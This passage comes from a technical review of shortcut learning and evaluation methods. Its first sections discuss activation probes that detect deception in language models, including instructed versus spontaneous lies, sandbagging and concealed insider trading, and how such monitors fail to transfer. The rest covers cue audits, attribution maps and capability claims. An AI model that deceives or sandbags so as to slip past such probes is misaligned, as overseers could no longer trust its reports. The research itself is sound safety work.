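| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 53.0% | 0.604 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception lost almost no performance when applied to instructed deception. The reverse transfer was worse, even with the best combination of token positions that Luikham found. An instruction that acts as a cue would produce this asymmetry, because a probe trained without instructions has to rely on features that instructed lies also contain, while one trained with them can rely on the instruction itself. Luikham offers two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces that make a probe more general, or the judge's less reliable labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting.

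The bottom row of the table shows that the activations contained little sign of spontaneous deception before the model began to answer. Yet a probe trained on activations from that point in the instructed set, where only the instruction distinguishes honest from deceptive examples, detected most spontaneous deception in the responses. The instruction and the spontaneous behaviour must therefore produce activations that have something in common.

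Transfer was much weaker when the probe had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed responses, it correctly classified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, though it correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses. A probe trained on spontaneous responses correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92.0% of instructed omissions. The first probe made no errors on instructed examples, so a developer who tested it only on those would badly overestimate its accuracy on spontaneous deception.

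Luikham also added the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations to the model's activations as it wrote. On the spontaneous prompts, the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but it can't rule out the instruction as a cue, because adding a direction that represents "I have been told to lie" should also make the model lie.

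The experiment covers one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote all the scenarios. Both sets may therefore share patterns that wouldn't appear in real conversations.

### Examples that another model wrote

Spontaneous deception is rare, so developers often have a different model write the training examples. The monitored model only reads them, and a probe learns from its activations. This data is *off-policy*, whereas *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes the on-policy setting as applying a detector to a model's own output.

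Who wrote the examples should matter more for detecting some properties than others. Whether a response contains instructions for making a weapon doesn't depend on who wrote it. But whether a false statement is a lie depends on what its author knew and intended, and a model reading someone else's lie may not represent it the way it represents its own.

Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested this for eight behaviours. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that they found that how the data was generated mattered much more for some behaviours than others, and most for those defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form. They also found that probes performed worse when the domain changed, with deception reportedly affected most, and concluded that closing this gap might take much more diverse training data. So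 using the monitored model's own responses wouldn't be enough if they all came from one kind of situation.

Checkervarty examined how much variety a probe needs. Four language models wrote conversations for probes that detect three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each property had four to six kinds of test conversation. For instruction following, one kind contained needless refusals and another contained replies that contradicted a document. In these tests, a good and a bad reply answered the same user message, so the topic couldn't reveal the label.

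He trained probes on 10 to 590 examples and fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L and U are its starting and final levels, k sets the steepness, and m is the number of examples that gives half the improvement. The median m was 22 for the high-stakes and harm probes, but 164 for instruction following.

Instruction following was harder to detect because probes transferred less well between kinds of conversation, not because the property is inherently harder. When a probe trained only on the kind of conversation used in the test, the median m was 11 for instruction following and 7 for the other two properties. When a probe trained on one generated kind and was tested on the others, the AUROC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instruction following. The order was the same on real examples.

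Generating more examples didn't make up for missing kinds of example. When the prompt described only the general idea of following instructions, the average AUROC was still just 0.71 after 590 examples. A probe trained on the test distribution reached 0.98, so the model's activations did contain the information. Checkervarty didn't test deception, but Luikham's results for fabrication and omission suggest that examples of one kind of lie may also be a poor substitute for examples of another.

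Kumar tried to add variety by having the models answer in different styles. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on plain responses had an average AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles, including pirate and poet. A probe also trained on four of those styles scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributes the failure to narrow training data, but the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain responses already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the choice of layer, with the extra styles adding about 0.06.

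### A wrong cue, or several kinds of deception?

A probe may transfer poorly between datasets because it learned a spurious cue, as the SynthCLIC detector apparently did, or because the model has no single internal representation of deception. In the second case, a probe that correctly detects one kind of deception would fail on another. More varied training data would help in both cases, but choosing a better direction would be enough only in the first.

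Kumar favours the second explanation. At 27 billion parameters, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on roleplayed deception and 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts its own belief. Using a more suitable layer didn't improve average transfer. However, if the representations were unrelated, AUROC should be near 0.5 on average. The 0.147 on MASK suggests that the probe responded to something that accompanied deception in the training data and honesty in MASK. That looks more like a spurious cue, although a single reversed result could also be an accident of how the two datasets differ.

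In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a better choice of direction would help. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on roleplayed deception and applied them to concealed insider trading and sandbagging. They described the activations by their top 100 *principal components*, the directions along which the roleplaying examples varied most. They then searched for a small set of these components on which a probe trained only on roleplaying would also work on the other task being tested.

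| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplaying, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen with labelled test-task examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test task, all 100 components | 0.950 or 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars list the values in the last row without naming the tasks. If the values follow the paper's usual order, the insider-trading figure is 0.936.

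The information needed to detect sandbagging was therefore present, but the ordinary probe used a direction that didn't transfer. The language model had seen only roleplaying examples, and it picked 19 components that seemed to describe a general contrast rather than the details of those scenes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports better transfer when probes use only a few directions, which were derived by giving the model different personas.

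This supports the spurious-cue explanation, but less strongly than the third row suggests. The search used labelled examples from the test task to choose about 14 of 100 components, so it could have combined several weak cues that happened to point the same way in both datasets, without finding a shared representation of deception. The language model's choice avoids this problem, but it closed only a quarter of the gap on sandbagging.

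*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiments, run mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes were trained on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

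The second dataset separates false statements from violated expectations. A probe that detected only false statements would score near 0 on it, and one that detected only violated expectations would score near 1, so a score near 0.5 matches neither kind of probe.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a common direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly between two datasets. This doesn't prove that the model has a single concept of deception, because one direction can combine a separate cue for each dataset. A stricter test would be to leave one kind of deception out of the training data and check whether the probe detects it.

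Ying and colleagues then removed the directions that worked on every type of statement and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked on their own type of statement but were close to chance on the others. The researchers conclude that general and specific representations of truth coexist. The specific directions could still be quirks of each dataset, since a language model wrote most of the statements. To check whether such directions affect a model's answers, the researchers added both kinds to the activations of a smaller Llama model as it answered 1,024 separate factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. A quirk of a dataset shouldn't improve answers to unrelated questions, but these effects are small.

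The evidence so far supports both explanations, for different failures. Kumar's comparison of successful and failed lies shows a probe following a cue, and the removal experiment suggests that some differences between kinds of untruth are real. Kumar's data would also allow a more direct test, in which a probe is trained to separate lies from correct answers using only examples where the model was told to lie. Since every example would contain the instruction, the probe couldn't use it to tell them apart. The questions would need to be ones the model can answer, since otherwise a failed lie might be a lucky guess. If that probe also detected spontaneous deception, the instruction could not explain its success.

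## How to test whether a model relies on a shortcut

A developer who suspects a shortcut needs to find out whether the cue is present in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether training on that data caused the model to use it. For the line-counting program, she could check whether the cue is present by trying to predict each label from the number of lines alone. To test whether the model uses it, she could add irrelevant lines to false puzzles and see whether the model's answers change to "true". To test whether the training data is the cause, she could train a second model on puzzles that all have fifteen lines and see whether its answers also depend on length.

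Whether the training data contains a shortcut and whether the model relies on one are questions that need separate evidence, because a model can ignore a cue in its training data or use one it learned elsewhere.

### Is the cue in the data?

A surface-only classifier looks for cues that a developer can write down as simple features:

1. Choose features that have no bearing on the task, such as length or the share of rare words.
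2. Calculate them for every example, or for every answer option.
3. Train a simple classifier on part of the data to predict the label from these features alone.
4. Test it on the rest, keeping all the options of a question in the same part.
5. Compare the score with guessing, separately for each type of task.

A score above chance means that a feature or combination of features predicts the label. A score at chance rules out only patterns in the listed features that are simple enough for the classifier to learn. Vompa and Tammet separate superficial features, such as word counts, from structural ones, such as the way the rules of a logic puzzle connect. A classifier that receives only counts will usually miss structural cues.

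Developers can run a *partial-input baseline* without a list of features. They hide a part of the input that the task requires, train an ordinary model on the rest, and test it on new examples with the same part hidden. This model can't do the intended task, so any score above chance comes from cues or background knowledge. Hu and colleagues did this by giving networks the RAVEN answer options without the grid.

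The method became common after two 2018 papers on natural language inference, where each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* hid the premise in ten datasets and recommended reporting the result for future datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* used a simple classifier that reads only single words and pairs of words. It classified a large share of the hypotheses in two standard test sets correctly, far more than always guessing the most common label would have.

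The second paper attributes the cues to the instructions given to crowd workers, who wrote hypotheses to fit each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does it to help provide for her family. If workers often make a sentence neutral by adding a purpose, a model can predict the label from the purpose alone. A language model that writes examples to fit a label could leave the same kind of cue.

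Partial-input baselines miss cues that involve both parts of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with code symbols that reveal the label only in combination, so a model can easily learn the code from the whole input but not from half of it. Ordinary data may contain such cues too. In the same paper, a BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with one word of the premise added, so the extra word let it correctly classify about 15% of the examples it had previously gotten wrong.

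These baselines also don't identify the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for it. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. The method counts how often each pattern occurs with each label, and keeps a pattern only if the association is statistically significant in two separate parts of the data. In MultiNLI, for instance, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The method can find only patterns that the language model proposes and can express in code.

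A strong association between a pattern and the label doesn't show that a trained model uses the pattern. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about natural language inference (NLI) models.

### Does the model use it?

The horse Hans could no longer answer questions when he couldn't see a human face. The equivalent test for a model uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue. For a cue associated with answer k,

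effect of the cue = average of [Pr(k | input with the cue) − Pr(k | same input without it)].

Tests of this type include comparing an agent's tool-call rates with and without a tag, and renaming the trains in a puzzle to expose listed answers. Adding a cue is usually easiest. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that includes the sentence "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C". If the model then chooses C more often, whether or not C is right, the sentence influences its answer.

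Removing a cue that is already part of a sentence is harder, because the edit may change the meaning. In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, one language model makes a small edit, a program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the right answer is still the same. If the edit fails either check, the first model tries again. On MultiNLI, BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, used six. On a sentiment task, the models used none of the patterns the search had found, and training methods meant to reduce reliance on those patterns didn't help.

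The test cannot always show which pattern changed the answer, because the editing model tried to remove all the patterns in a sentence at once. It also depends on the second language model detecting small changes in meaning.

*Conflict examples* are ones in which the cue points to the wrong answer. They need no editing if the data already contains some. Ravuru and Srivastava use them to screen patterns before making pairs, by calculating

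Pr(model answers k | cue present, right answer is not k)

and checking whether it is higher than the rate on examples without the cue. The type of error matters here. Park and colleagues' network usually chose the answer that matched the texture, whereas a merely confused network would have spread its errors over the other answers.

Naturally occurring conflict examples may be unusual in other ways. For example, a false logic puzzle with 80 rules is rare in Rule-Priority data, and it is also long. If the cue is always right in the data, the developer has to construct conflict examples.

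Unlike pairs and conflict examples, a test on data from a different generator, such as the switch between Rule-Priority and Label-Priority puzzles, doesn't require the tester to suspect a particular cue. But a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the new examples may be more difficult or have an unfamiliar format. Accuracy can also stay high when the model relies on a shortcut, if both generators leave the same cue.

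In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched photographs for small sets of *frequencies* that were enough for a trained network to recognise a class. An image's frequencies range from broad areas of light and dark to very fine detail. The sets contained about 5% of the frequencies and mostly corresponded to textures. Networks that relied on them could do well on new test sets that kept the textures, but this reliance hurt them on drawings and other renditions. A developer who tested only on sets that kept the textures could conclude that the network had no shortcut.

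### Did training on the cue cause the use?

A developer can test whether a model relies on a cue by training matched models that differ only in whether the cue predicts the label in their training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats, averaged over five random starts for each of five ways of splitting the data.

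| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

When the watermark stopped predicting the answer, the AUROC fell by 0.133 for the networks in the top row and by 0.001 for those in the middle row. The difference, 0.132, is the effect of training on the correlation between watermark and answer. The middle row is a better control than the bottom row because the bottom-row networks had never seen a watermark, and they also did slightly worse when one appeared.

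Matched training is much more expensive for language models, but Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did it with Olmo-3-7B in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. In a late stage of this model's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". When the researchers made the base model start its response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%.

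To find out whether the data caused this, they ran a shortened version of that stage once on the original data and once on each of two edited versions. All three runs used the same starting checkpoint, order of examples and random seed. One edited version replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. This is very strong evidence that the data can make an arbitrary word set off reasoning. Here the word leads the model to work the problem out, so it isn't a shortcut, but the same design would work for a harmful cue.

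"Okay" still worked as a cue after the edit removed it from that stage's data, with 38.3% accuracy, probably because it had already improved accuracy before the stage began. Comparing models with matched training therefore shows only what the edited data adds. If two models both use a cue, they may have learned it in the training they share.

A single pair of runs can also mislead when several rules fit the data equally well. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers to choose between two conflicting values for the same fact, using data in which two cues always agreed. Every run reached at least 99.9% accuracy. They edited the inputs so that the cues disagreed and measured how often the edit pushed the model in a given direction. In 13 of the 25 settings, this share differed by more than 0.3 among three runs that varied only in random seed, and the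 largest difference was 0.879. A developer with one run per setting could easily have mistaken a difference between seeds for an effect of the data.

### A worked example: the GooseReason audit

Xin tested whether GooseReason-0.7M contains a shortcut and whether models use it. The right option in this multiple-choice dataset is original text, and the wrong ones are generated. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) built the dataset with GPT-5, which chose the passages to hide and wrote at least ten wrong replacements for each. They asked for replacements similar in style and length to the original, which should have made the original harder to pick out.

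For the presence test, Xin calculated five features for each of 315,499 options: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and the mix of parts of speech. A classifier made of many small decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.562 overall, 0.584 on mathematics and 0.583 on science, but only 0.416 on code. Xin inspected ten code questions and found that every wrong option was the right answer with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">", so the right and wrong options were almost identical in style.

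This explains why the classifier found no useful cue in the code, but not why it scored below 0.5. Identical groups should give 0.5, and with over 111,000 code options, chance is very unlikely to produce 0.416. Options from the same question may have ended up in both the training and test parts. A right answer in the test part would then have only wrong near-copies in the training part, so a flexible classifier would tend to label it wrong. Logistic regression, which can't memorise near-copies, scored 0.503. Splitting the data by question would show whether this overlap caused the low score.

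The right answers to the code questions may not be human-written either, because Lu and colleagues took them from a part of another collection that contains a teacher model's solutions. If so, the code options don't contrast real text with generated text, which is another reason to expect little difference in style between them.

For the use test, Xin made a control version of the data by having a language model paraphrase all the mathematics and science options and restyle the code. Xin then trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original data and another on the control version, and tested both on 900 new questions in three forms. In the last form, all the options were reworded except one wrong option, which kept its original text. The *exploitation gap* is

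accuracy with all options reworded − accuracy with one wrong option restored.

| Training data | Original questions | All options reworded | One wrong option restored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Reworded | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

Xin expected the model trained on the original data to show a larger gap if it had learned to use the cue. Its gap was slightly smaller, so Xin concluded that the cue was detectable but the model hadn't learned to use it with this amount of training.

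The result is too imprecise to support much. An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is about 0.014 for p = 0.212 and n = 900. If the accuracies were independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.019, and the difference between the gaps would have one of about 0.027. The observed difference of −0.006 is therefore compatible with anything from about −0.06 to +0.05. Since the same questions appear in each form, the true range is probably narrower, but it would have to be several times narrower to make the difference meaningful. This calculation also leaves out the variation between training runs. Xin trained each model once, and Liao and Liang's experiment shows how much the seed can matter.

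The low accuracy is a more basic problem. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, and both models did only slightly better than that on the original questions. They did worse than guessing on the two forms that determine the gap, possibly because some of their answers weren't valid letters or because the rewording damaged some questions. Xin reports no score for the model before training, so it isn't clear that training taught it anything.

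The models may have trained too little to learn the task well. In 60 steps with a batch size of eight, each model saw at most 480 questions and attempted each one twice. The training method compares the two attempts, so the model learns only when one is right and the other is wrong. With a 28% chance of success on each attempt, this happens about 40% of the time (2 × 0.28 × 0.72), or on fewer than 200 questions. The models also had to answer within 16 tokens, without reasoning first. A model that has barely learned the task gives little evidence about which cues a well-trained model would use.

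The restored wrong option creates a different difficulty because it is generated text, and the suspected shortcut is to prefer human text. It has the style of the wrong answers in the original training data, so a model that had learned the shortcut should avoid it and become more accurate. A better test would offer a human-written passage that is wrong in that place, such as one from elsewhere in the same document.

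The control version may also still have contained the cue. In the undergraduate thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) planted words and other tokens in training examples and then had language models paraphrase the examples. Paraphrasing didn't reliably remove the planted tokens, and those that remained were enough to affect the trained models. Xin could check the control data by running the surface-only classifier on it again.

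The same thesis suggests a *positive control*, a cue that the test should detect. Mateos Salles found that a single planted token could control a model's predictions after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Xin also used a version of LoRA. If Xin added such a token to every correct option and the same 60 steps still produced no gap, the test could not detect even an obvious shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick's experiment with word overlap included a similar control.

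Lu and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence. They trained a 4B model on other data until it stopped improving, then continued with GooseReason added. Its average score rose by 2.27 points, whereas continuing without GooseReason lowered it by 0.79. Most of the benchmarks weren't multiple-choice, so a habit of choosing human-looking options couldn't have helped on those. The model must have learned something useful, though it may also have used the cue on some training questions.

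### Looking inside the model

The tests described so far examine inputs and outputs. Methods that examine the model's internal calculations can suggest cues that nobody had thought to test.

An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used such maps to find shortcuts that nobody had planted. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, they combined 2,597 older chest X-rays of patients without COVID-19 and 535 X-rays from a newer public collection. They then trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a medical image model.

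A model that classified scans as positive or negative for COVID-19 had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified all the older scans correctly, but in the newer collection it labelled 40% of the scans without COVID-19 as positive. Kauffmann and colleagues used maps that show why a model represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, the similarity came from text annotations printed on both images.

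They found the same sensitivity to text in the general image model CLIP, where a logo in the corner made two pictures of garbage trucks look similar to the model. Here they also tested the effect by adding the logo to every picture, which lowered a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy in identifying types of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a system that finds manufacturing defects by comparing a picture of a product with pictures of good ones. The maps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background, a weakness that the ordinary test didn't reveal. When they switched to a resizing program that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures were better.

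Those follow-up tests matter because an attribution map can highlight a feature that the model hasn't learned to use. Clark and colleagues applied five common attribution methods to their cat and dog networks, and all five highlighted the watermark, even in networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the answer in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, so they might also highlight printed text on an X-ray, which has sharp edges, even if the model doesn't use it.

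A network might legitimately process a watermark to ignore it, so a map that gives the watermark some importance isn't necessarily wrong. But a developer who saw only the maps couldn't have told the networks with the shortcut from those without it. The same problem affects methods that combine many maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method that groups the maps of many examples into clusters, so that a person can look for distinct strategies. This makes an unexpected cue easier to notice, but the person still has to test whether the model uses it.

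Probes produce false positives for a similar reason. A probe can read a cue from a model's activations even if the answers don't depend on it, as Singh found with speakers' names. To test use, a researcher can remove the direction that the probe found. If h is the list of activations and u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

They have no component along u, so if the model's answers on conflict examples improve, it was probably using information in that direction.

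This test can mislead if the direction also carries information about the task, which is likely when cue and label were correlated in the probe's training data. Suppose the task's direction v also has length 1, and u · v = 0.6. Removing u then reduces the signal along v to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of its original size. Accuracy on ordinary examples could fall because the model has lost part of the task signal, and a researcher might mistake this for evidence of a shortcut. A researcher could also miss a real shortcut, since the model may store the cue in other directions too and continue to use it.

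Researchers can remove larger components in the same way. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. This is useful if text is irrelevant to the task, but it would damage a model that has to read signs.

### What a passed test leaves open

With all these methods, a passed test rules out only the cues it varied. If a model's accuracy stays the same when every logic puzzle has fifteen lines, the model isn't relying on the number of lines, but it could still be counting how often the query appears. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that tests that alter inputs generally need someone who knows the subject to decide what to alter. Automatic searches and attribution maps can add to the list of possible shortcuts, but they can't show that the list is complete.

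A developer can miss even a listed cue by varying the cues one at a time. Suppose true puzzles are longer and also mention the query more often, and the model answers "true" if it detects either cue. Removing one cue from a true puzzle leaves the other, so the answer stays the same in both tests and the model appears to rely on neither. Removing both would reveal the shortcut. Ten suspected cues can be kept or removed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a cue that nobody suspected would be present in all of them.

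## What performance on generated tasks says about capability

A developer who has looked for shortcuts still has to decide how to interpret a score as evidence of a capability. A high score is misleading if the model used a shortcut to get it, and so is a low score if something other than inability caused the wrong answers, such as a puzzle with no solution.

Cognitive scientists face the same problem with children and animals. They distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. A child who can add may still fail an addition test because she can't read the instructions. Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone argued that performance may not reflect competence because people and machines take a test under different conditions.

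A model can have a capability without working the way people do, as long as its own method works under all the conditions that the claim of capability covers. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of visual reasoning tasks that earlier work had suggested require feedback mechanisms. The study found that these mechanisms might not be necessary.

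### How much a perfect score is worth

Suppose a model is one of two types. The capable type answers 99% of items from any generator correctly. The shortcut type scores 95.5% on the generator it trained on and 57.3% on another, as BERT did on the deepest logic puzzles in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If the model answers 20 out of 20 items correctly, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of that result for the capable type divided by its probability for the shortcut type.

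| Source of the items | Capable type | Shortcut type | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training generator | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 | 0.955²⁰ = 0.398 | about 2 to 1 |
| Other generator | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 | 0.573²⁰ = 0.0000146 | about 56,000 to 1 |

The ratio multiplies the developer's starting odds. If she thought there was a 1% chance that the model was the capable type, a perfect score on the training generator raises this to about 2%, while a perfect score on the other generator raises it to 99.8%.

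She could get equally strong evidence from about 300 correct answers in a row on the training generator, but even the capable type would do that only 5% of the time. A single mistake also matters more on the training generator. A score of 19 out of 20 there favours the shortcut type by about 2 to 1, while the same score on the other generator still favours the capable type by about 760 to 1.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the type of model is fixed. Generated items often violate this assumption because they share a template. In the extreme case, a model gets either the whole batch right or the whole batch wrong. Twenty correct answers then provide only as much evidence as one, and the ratio on the other generator falls to 0.99 / 0.573, or about 1.7 to 1.

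The test also has to use items on which the two types differ. At depth 2, BERT scored 99.3% on the other generator's puzzles, so the developer would learn practically nothing from a perfect score there.

Finally, the calculation considers only two types of model. BERT trained on both generators would be a third, because it scored 95.6% on the deepest puzzles from the mixture but 55.2% on those from a slightly altered generator. Twenty correct answers on puzzles from the mixture would favour capability by only 2 to 1, even though the mixture combines two generators, whereas 20 on puzzles from the altered generator would favour it by more than 100,000 to 1. A second generator provides strong evidence only if the cues that the model learned no longer predict the answers to its puzzles.

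### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that could predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

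They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. On new simulated systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Even after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

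Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems, then used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

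The individual formulas may mean little, because symbolic regression will return some formula even for bad predictions. The failure on forces is more informative, and so is a similar experiment with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves usually proposed legal next moves. When trained further to reconstruct the board, the models often got it wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the models had kept track of enough of the board to continue the game.

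The researchers then tested whether the models used the board when learning new tasks, by repeatedly training each model on a small set of examples in which every board was randomly labeled 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for lists that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is best, the transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the same-board test and 0.624 on the different-board test. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the model more likely to use the board.

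*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of particular design choices. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead and added noise to past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up.

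They also varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, the force was almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so. This makes sense, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

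A model that sees only two positions needs the acceleration, which gravity determines, while one that sees 100 can continue the curve.

This is good evidence that transformers can represent forces, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The newer simulation had one planet and a fixed strength of gravity, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. The probes also show that the force could be read from the model's activations, whereas the earlier experiment tested whether the model could use what it had learned on a new task.

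The reply also strengthens the case against judging a model by its predictions alone. The models with long histories predicted future positions more accurately because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the model with the best score would therefore have chosen one that uses Kepler's method rather than Newton's. That model is fine for predicting similar orbits, but its score wouldn't support a claim that it has learned mechanics.

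### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used generated puzzles to argue that reasoning models had a fundamental weakness (*The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The best-known puzzle in the paper is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

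Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four types of puzzle. On every type, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop generalisable reasoning.

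*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the tests did not separate reasoning failures from other problems. The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the original study included such puzzles and counted them as failures.

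If a share u of the items has no solution, even a perfect solver can score at most 1 − u. On the generated websites where agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks, a perfect agent would have scored no higher than 48.6%, which would have understated its capability.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version of their paper and noted that most of the models they tested failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved these small puzzles with little trouble. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So not all reasoning models failed on small puzzles, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

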